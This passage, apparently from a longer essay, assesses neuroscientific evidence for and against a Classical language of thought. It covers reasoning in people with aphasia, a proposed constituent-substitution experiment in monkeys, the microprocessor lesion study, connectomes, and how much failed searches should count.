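Veselic and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus may send replayed sequences to the cortex as "instruction sets", and they regard binding items to roles as a key ingredient of a language of thought. If they are right, the brain can quickly combine stored parts by activating them one after another, even if it doesn't bring them together in space. Whether those parts are digits depends on whether small variations in the signal for "swap" affect the next step, which MEG decoders that are right 60% of the time cannot measure.

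### Reasoning without the language network

Speaking, writing, listening and reading all engage the same set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, call this the language network. It responds to both word meanings and grammar. Imaging it can therefore test fairly directly whether people think in the language they speak, as many philosophers have held. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson report that the network is largely inactive when people do arithmetic, read computer code, solve logical problems or think about what others believe.

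The most detailed test of logic is *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, by Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026). They located the language network in each of 29 adults by comparing its response to sentences with its response to lists of made-up words. Subgroups of 17 to 23 people then did each of three reasoning tasks. In one, they worked out rules that turned one list of numbers into another, such as "add 2 to every number". In another, they judged arguments of two kinds:

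- Easier: If the block is large, it isn't yellow. The block is large, so it isn't yellow.
- Harder: If the block is large, it isn't yellow. The block is yellow, so it isn't large.

The third task was to find the odd one out among geometric patterns.

If people reason in sentences, harder reasoning should increase activity in the language network. Sentences raised its activity by 1.55 percentage points more than made-up words did. Working out a rule raised it by only 0.26 points more than applying a known one, and harder patterns made no reliable difference. Neither did harder arguments, although the network did respond to arguments, perhaps because it processed their sentences while other areas handled the logic. Rules and patterns engaged a network that responds to many kinds of demanding task, while the harder arguments engaged a different set of frontal and parietal areas.

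Kean and colleagues also tested two men, S.A. and G.S., who had severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Both struggled to work out who did what to whom in sentences like "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet S.A. solved 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. solved 39 of 40, scores comparable to those of healthy people their age. Both men also scored well above average on a test of completing geometric patterns.

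Two people are a small sample, but one person who can reason without grammar is enough to refute the claim that reasoning always requires it. The claim that reasoning requires words is harder to refute. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* (2015) found that 70% of patients could discover at least two of the sorting rules in a card game, but none of these patients had a severe loss of comprehension. Patients who had mainly lost grammar often did well. These results suggest that reasoning is separate from grammar but not from word meanings. Kean and colleagues reply that strokes often damage neighbouring areas together, so a patient can lose both abilities even if neither depends on the other. Their scans support this reply, since the language network handles word meanings too. But neither the scans nor the patients, who had spoken English for decades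 before their injuries, can show whether children need language to learn to reason.

### Which medium is left

These findings are strong evidence against natural language as the medium in which adults do logic. They aren't evidence against Fodor, who always held that Mentalese was distinct from English. They could even be read as support for him, and *Seeing inferences* (2023), a study of reasoning without words, reads them that way. It found that ruling out a possibility by watching a scene engaged a network much like the one for verbal reasoning. It concludes that the brain may represent logical forms and apply rules to them whether the problem is presented in words or pictures. But two tasks can engage the same areas while using different neurons, or different codes, within them.

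Kean and colleagues list several alternatives to natural language. People might build mental models of the possibilities, reuse templates from familiar situations, apply rules to abstract symbols, or use a probabilistic language of thought. Only the last two are languages of thought in the usual sense, and even they need not be digital in the brain. Fedorenko and colleagues say it is an open question whether thinking relies on symbols, on the graded patterns of neural networks, or on both.

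The findings raise a different problem for Piccinini, because all his evidence for a Nonclassical LOT comes from language. He cites three kinds: the brain represents the structure of sentences when people use language, many people experience some of their thoughts as inner speech, and some thoughts have features, such as tense and grammatical person, that are not known to exist outside language. None of this conflicts with the imaging results, and he leaves room for an inner language partly independent of the spoken one. But if logic happens mostly outside the language network, this evidence shows that people have language-like representations, but not that people reason with them.

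A Nonclassical LOT could still extend to reasoning. In Kean's experiment, the language network responded no more strongly to arguments about blocks than to arguments about "teps", a made-up word. The researchers suggest that the network treats both words as variables, extracts the bare relations from the sentences and passes them to the areas that draw the conclusion. Its output would need something that functions like *if* and *not*, so it might well be language-like. But a set of mental models could also serve those functions, and the scans do not distinguish between the two possibilities.

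## What findings would decide the question

A finding can decide between two theories only if they predict different results. Brain scans could not show whether people reason by applying rules to symbols or by building mental models, because both theories predicted much the same activity. The table gives a test for each part that a Classical architecture needs.

| Requirement | Finding in favour | Finding against | Nearest existing method |
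|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many state types, restored after disturbance | A small disturbance fades and changes nothing later; a large one produces another state from a fixed set | The next step changes in proportion to the disturbance | Disturbing activity with light during a delay, as Inagaki and colleagues did in mice |
| Unambiguous order | Rearranging the same states changes the conclusion, and each position keeps its item separate | Items in neighbouring positions blend, and the blending causes errors | Decoding the item in each position, as Xie and colleagues did with remembered dots |
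| Operations that treat any filler alike | An animal applies a practised operation to an item it has never used it on, and the same circuit does the work | Success depends on practice with that particular item | Recording while monkeys reverse a sequence, with some items left out of their training |
| Addresses separable from content | A label retrieves whatever the animal last stored under it, with no reminder of the content | Only part of the content, or something similar, brings the memory back | Recording the labels that chickadees form for caches, and reactivating cells with light |
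| Storage distinct from processing | Researchers can change one stored fact without changing how any circuit handles other facts | Changing a stored fact always changes how the circuit handles other inputs | Altering engram cells while an animal draws an inference |
| Stored instructions and control | Replacing a stored state makes the same circuit perform a different operation on any data, without practice | Each routine depends on its own connections, which only practice can change | Decoding memorised operations, as Veselic and colleagues did, and then disrupting them |

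The weak version of Classical LOT requires states that the brain restores after a disturbance, an order among them, and operations that work the same way whatever fills a role. The moderate version adds addresses and separate storage, and the strong version adds stored instructions. Only the test for restored states separates Classical from Nonclassical theories, because graded patterns can also have an order, occupy roles and be stored at addresses. But a circuit can pass that test without containing anything like a sentence. The circuit in the mouse experiment had two stable states, one for each direction of licking, and no way to combine them. Researchers would therefore need to find one system that passes several of the tests in the same task.

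Evidence of separate storage can also mislead. People with damage to the hippocampus often reason normally but cannot remember new events, which suggests that memory is separate from reasoning. But the hippocampus could store events in the same connections that process them. A computer's memory sends the processor a copy of what it holds. To show that the brain does the same, researchers would also have to find the stored pattern, or a reliable translation of it, in the circuit that does the reasoning.

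### Replacing one constituent

The most informative experiment would change one symbol in a thought and leave the rest alone. Someone who believes that Ann loves Bob, and that whoever loves Bob is kind, concludes that Ann is kind. If researchers replaced the neural state for Ann in the first belief with the one for Carol, that person should conclude that Carol is kind and still name Bob as the one loved.

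Nobody can do this in people, but a version with pictures might work in monkeys. Suppose a monkey has learned that six pictures form three pairs: fish and cup, boat and drum, key and leaf. On each trial it sees two pictures one after the other, such as the fish and then the key, and remembers them through a delay. A cue then signals whether it should choose the first picture, the second picture or the first picture's partner.

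1. Researchers record the activity for each picture in each position, and measure how much it varies from trial to trial.
2. During the delay, they use light to excite some neurons and silence others, so that the activity for "fish, first" becomes the activity for "boat, first".
3. Only then does the cue appear. The monkey should now choose the boat as the first picture, the key as the second, and the drum as the first picture's partner. It did not know the question when its activity changed, so the researchers cannot simply have pushed it towards one movement.
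4. On other trials, they move the activity slightly towards "boat", but no further than it strays on ordinary fish trials. If the state for the fish is a digit, this should not affect the monkey's choice, its speed or the neural activity at the next step.

The monkey's choices alone might not reveal a graded code, because it has to pick one picture or another. If the activity were 90% fish and 10% boat, the monkey might still choose the fish every time. Researchers could detect a graded code by repeating the small push during a chain of operations that should leave the answer unchanged, such as swapping the two pictures and swapping them back. Suppose each push moves the activity a tenth of the way from fish to boat. If the circuit preserves these shifts, five pushes would take the activity halfway, and the monkey would have to guess. If the circuit restores the state after each operation,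 every push would start from "fish" again and the shifts would not accumulate.

If the substitution changed the answers as predicted and the small pushes had no effect, the monkey's brain would have a constituent that behaves like a digit and is shared by several operations. This would be the best evidence yet for weak Classical LOT, at least in this task. If the substitution worked but small pushes slowed the monkey or caused more mistakes, the constituent would be real but graded, as a Nonclassical theory predicts. If the monkey chose the boat as the first picture but still chose the cup, the fish's partner, when asked for the partner, the two operations would not be using the same constituent. If nothing changed, the researchers would learn little, because they might have stimulated the wrong neurons.

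The result is informative only if the change is small. Otherwise, researchers could get the behaviour they wanted by turning the system into a different one, without understanding how the original worked. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) defines success in terms of minimal interventions for a similar reason.

Researchers have made such substitutions in artificial networks, where they can set the activity of every unit. Tian and colleagues recorded the activity for each stroke a monkey drew, in the ventral premotor cortex, but did not replace one stroke's activity with another's. Doing so would be a good first test in brains. If these patterns of activity are symbols, replacing the one for a planned circle with the one for an L should make the monkey draw its own habitual L, at the right place and size, without changing the other strokes.

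Researchers can now target neurons very precisely with light, but choosing the right ones is difficult. Zhang (2025), in *Enhancing the causal predictive power in recurrent network models of neural dynamics*, notes that stimulating neurons chosen at random, or because they respond to something in the task, often has weak or counter-intuitive effects. Researchers might solve this by training an artificial network to reproduce the recorded activity and using it to plan the stimulation, though it is uncertain how reliably such networks predict its effects.

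### What neuroscientists would see in a computer chip

An experiment on a microprocessor shows why neuroscientists might miss a Classical architecture even if the brain had one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, as it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

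First they removed each transistor in turn, much as a neuroscientist might study brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. Each transistor does a small job that isn't specific to any game, such as helping to add two digits, but a researcher who saw only these results might wrongly conclude that some transistors are dedicated to Donkey Kong.

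Other methods were just as misleading. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, although they played no direct part in setting it. Average activity in each region of the chip showed brain-like rhythms, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for tracing influence correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

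In a result especially relevant to Classical LOT, Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the chip's transistors to six underlying patterns and compared these with 25 known signals in the chip. Two patterns matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. So the recordings contained traces of a clock and a read/write memory, but the researchers could identify them only because they had a list of known signals, and neuroscientists have no such list for the brain.

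The chip should have been easier to understand than a brain, because it has only one type of transistor, no randomness and far fewer parts. But starting up a game involves many operations at once, and Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one sum. They also think that a correct hypothesis about the chip's structure would have been fairly easy to test. Their study is therefore a reason to prefer targeted experiments, like the one with the fish and the boat, to searching without a hypothesis.

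In reply, Piccinini cites the reconstruction of the chip that James, Silverman and Silverman (2010) describe in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*. They photographed the chip's surface, stripped it down to its lowest layer and photographed it again. They then traced the outline of every region in the photographs and used simple rules about which layers connect to produce a complete diagram of the wires and transistors. They made eight errors in more than 20,000 components, corrected them along the way, and had a working simulation as soon as they finished tracing.

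This reconstruction was impressive, but it supports Piccinini's argument less than he suggests. James and colleagues knew from the start that they were studying a computer. The chip's instruction set was public, and they understood how a transistor works. They discovered how the physical parts carry out those instructions. Jonas and Kording built on this reconstruction, so they had the full wiring diagram and the state of every transistor, but the standard methods still did not reveal the chip's organisation. Detailed data are enough for someone who already knows what kind of machine they are studying, and that is what is in dispute about the brain.

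### What wiring diagrams and large recordings add

Neuroscientists are beginning to get data of this kind from animals. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Scientists have mapped every connection in the brain and nerve cord of a fruit fly, the first such map of an adult male animal, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. The map contains 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*; a human brain has roughly 86 billion. In mammals, researchers have mapped only small pieces, such as a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) reports an estimate that a map of the whole mouse brain would fill about a million laptops.

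A connectome can reveal candidates for digital parts. Kyllmann and Keesey describe two types of visual neuron in flies that suppress each other through intermediate cells. Researchers guessed from the wiring that the circuit works as a toggle switch between two signals about fly-sized objects, and experiments then confirmed that aggressive behaviour depends on it. In electronics, two elements that suppress each other can store a binary digit. But the wiring does not show whether the fly's circuit stays in one state after its input ends, as a memory would, or just compares the two inputs at each moment.

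Connectomes could also count against some proposals. For example, a proposal would fail if no pathway ran from its supposed store to the circuit that would use the store's contents. Connectomes map only the connections between cells, so they cannot test Gallistel's suggestion that molecules inside neurons store numbers.

The maps also leave out much of what determines how a circuit behaves. Researchers have to infer which synapses excite and which inhibit, and can only estimate their strength. The maps don't record the chemicals that alter a circuit's activity, or how its connections change with learning. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran found that two simulated networks with identical wiring can behave differently because their neurons and synapses have different properties. Recording from a small subset of the neurons can be enough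 to remove this ambiguity.

Knowing what a circuit is for also helps. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network with the fly's wiring and adjusted the unknown properties until it could detect motion. The network then predicted how real neurons respond. This makes connectomes look more promising than the chip experiment does, but nobody can yet describe what a reasoning circuit does as precisely as we can describe motion detection.

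The largest data set that combines neural activity with wiring comes from one mouse. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse looked at natural and artificial images. These recordings are matched to a map of more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, although researchers have checked the tracing for only some of the neurons. To look for symbols, researchers would need similar data from an animal combining facts it had memorised, and would need to disturb its neural activity as well as record it.

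### How much a failed search counts

The value of a failed search depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let d be the probability that a method would find Classical machinery if the brain had it, and suppose that the method never gives a false alarm. For someone who starts with even odds, the probability that the machinery exists after the search finds nothing is

(1 − d) / (2 − d)

Suppose the probability that the brain contains the machinery the Classical language of thought requires is 50%, and then a search fails to find it. If the method would detect the machinery 20% of the time when it is present, the probability falls only to 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. With a 90% detection rate, it falls to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

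Several weak searches that find nothing can together be strong evidence against the architecture. Suppose the probability that it exists starts at 50%, and each search has a 20% chance of detecting it if it does. Ten independent failures would lower that probability to about 10%, almost as low as one failure of a search with a 90% chance of detecting it. If the failures weren't independent, for example because all ten methods averaged over too many neurons to detect a digit, they would be little more evidence than one.

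Nobody knows d, the probability that the usual methods of neuroscience would identify a Classical machine if given one, but researchers could estimate it by testing the methods on systems they have built themselves. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes a simulated zebrafish in which researchers know every connection and internal state, so they can check whether a method recovers the true mechanism. They could run the same test on simulated neural systems, some wired as Classical machines and others as graded networks with the same abilities. The proportion of Classical machines that a method identified would estimate d, and the proportion of graded networks that it mistook for Classical machines would estimate its false positive rate.

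### The elimination argument

Piccinini describes his case as an eliminative induction, which means supporting one hypothesis by ruling out its rivals. It has roughly these steps:

1. If thought is Classical, the brain must contain a digital code and the parts that process it.
2. The brain's codes, operations, organisation, memory and way of learning are unlike those of a digital computer.
3. Therefore the brain does not have a Classical architecture.
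4. The way people use language shows that some neural representations are language-like.
5. Therefore the brain has a Nonclassical language of thought.

The argument requires only that the brain lack one essential part, so a few weak points in the second step would not defeat it. One of these is his evidence about organisation. He argues that moderate and strong Classical LOT need separate modules, whereas many brain structures contribute to several functions and several structures can perform the same one. But general-purpose computers also reuse their parts constantly. Almost half the transistors in Jonas and Kording's chip were necessary for all three games. His evidence that the brain's operations vary by degrees with the task matters more, but it is further evidence about whether the code is graded and little evidence about modules.

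He also argues that the brain learns while it processes information, whereas digital systems have to keep the two apart. But a digital spam filter can update its stored word counts after every message it sorts. The brain seems to differ in using the same connections for both learning and processing. This counts against a separate memory if the facts people reason with are stored in those connections, which is the usual view but not Gallistel's.

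If molecules inside neurons did the reasoning and spike trains only carried the results, thought would be Classical. Piccinini argues that even if Gallistel is right, tiny digital computers inside neurons would not support Classical LOT, because their results would have to become spike trains before they could affect behaviour, and spike trains are not digital. This seems wrong, because a laptop is still a digital computer even though it has to turn its results into sound waves before anyone can hear them. Piccinini's better objection is that there is no evidence that neurons contain such computers.

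The evidence about memory, modules and learning mostly does not count against weak Classical LOT, because this version does not require a separate memory. Piccinini objects that it explains little, since it allows the brain to be one huge undivided finite-state machine, but that would not make it false. It is also the closest of the three versions to Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 definition. The only evidence he has against it is his evidence that neural codes and operations are graded.

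Piccinini also puts the burden of proof on anyone who believes in a hidden Classical architecture. It is sensible not to believe in one without evidence, but that does not support his conclusion that the evidence rules the Classical theory out. A doctor with no evidence of a broken rib should not diagnose one, but should look at an X-ray before ruling it out.

The same rule applies to Nonclassical theories. Piccinini admits that no one knows precisely how neural systems process language-like representations. But his theory requires only the kinds of codes and circuits that neuroscientists have already observed, and the best artificial systems for handling language also use graded codes. This is a good reason to think his theory more probable than the Classical one. To show that the Classical theory is false, researchers would have to fail to find the architecture it requires in a search that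 would probably have found it if it existed.

### Where absence counts

The search has been thorough enough to count against one kind of digit, the spike. Physiologists have recorded spikes for decades and know that their rate and timing affect what the receiving cells do. If individual spikes were the digits of a general code, researchers would very probably have noticed. The failure to find repeating spike patterns that carry extra information is also strong evidence against such a code, though mainly for the early stages of vision.

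Researchers have barely begun to look for stable states in groups of neurons. Few experiments have disturbed a state and checked whether it recovers, and the one in mice found that it usually did. Nobody has done this while an animal combined several items in a reasoning task. The failure to find digits of this kind is therefore weak evidence that they don't exist.

At least in monkeys remembering dots, researchers who looked for order found it encoded in graded patterns. This is better evidence for a Nonclassical code than a failed search for order would be. Most experiments have used items on which the animals had trained, so whether the brain's operations treat all fillers alike remains largely untested.

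The changes that learning makes in synapses are positive evidence against a separate memory for long-term storage. But few laboratories have looked for readable records inside neurons or for labels that work like addresses, so the failure to find them is much weaker evidence.

Researchers have studied stored instructions the least. The experiment with memorised programs gives some support to the idea that people store instructions, and the lack of better evidence is little reason to accept or reject that idea. But strong Classical LOT also needs a digital code, so every doubt about restored states applies to that view too.
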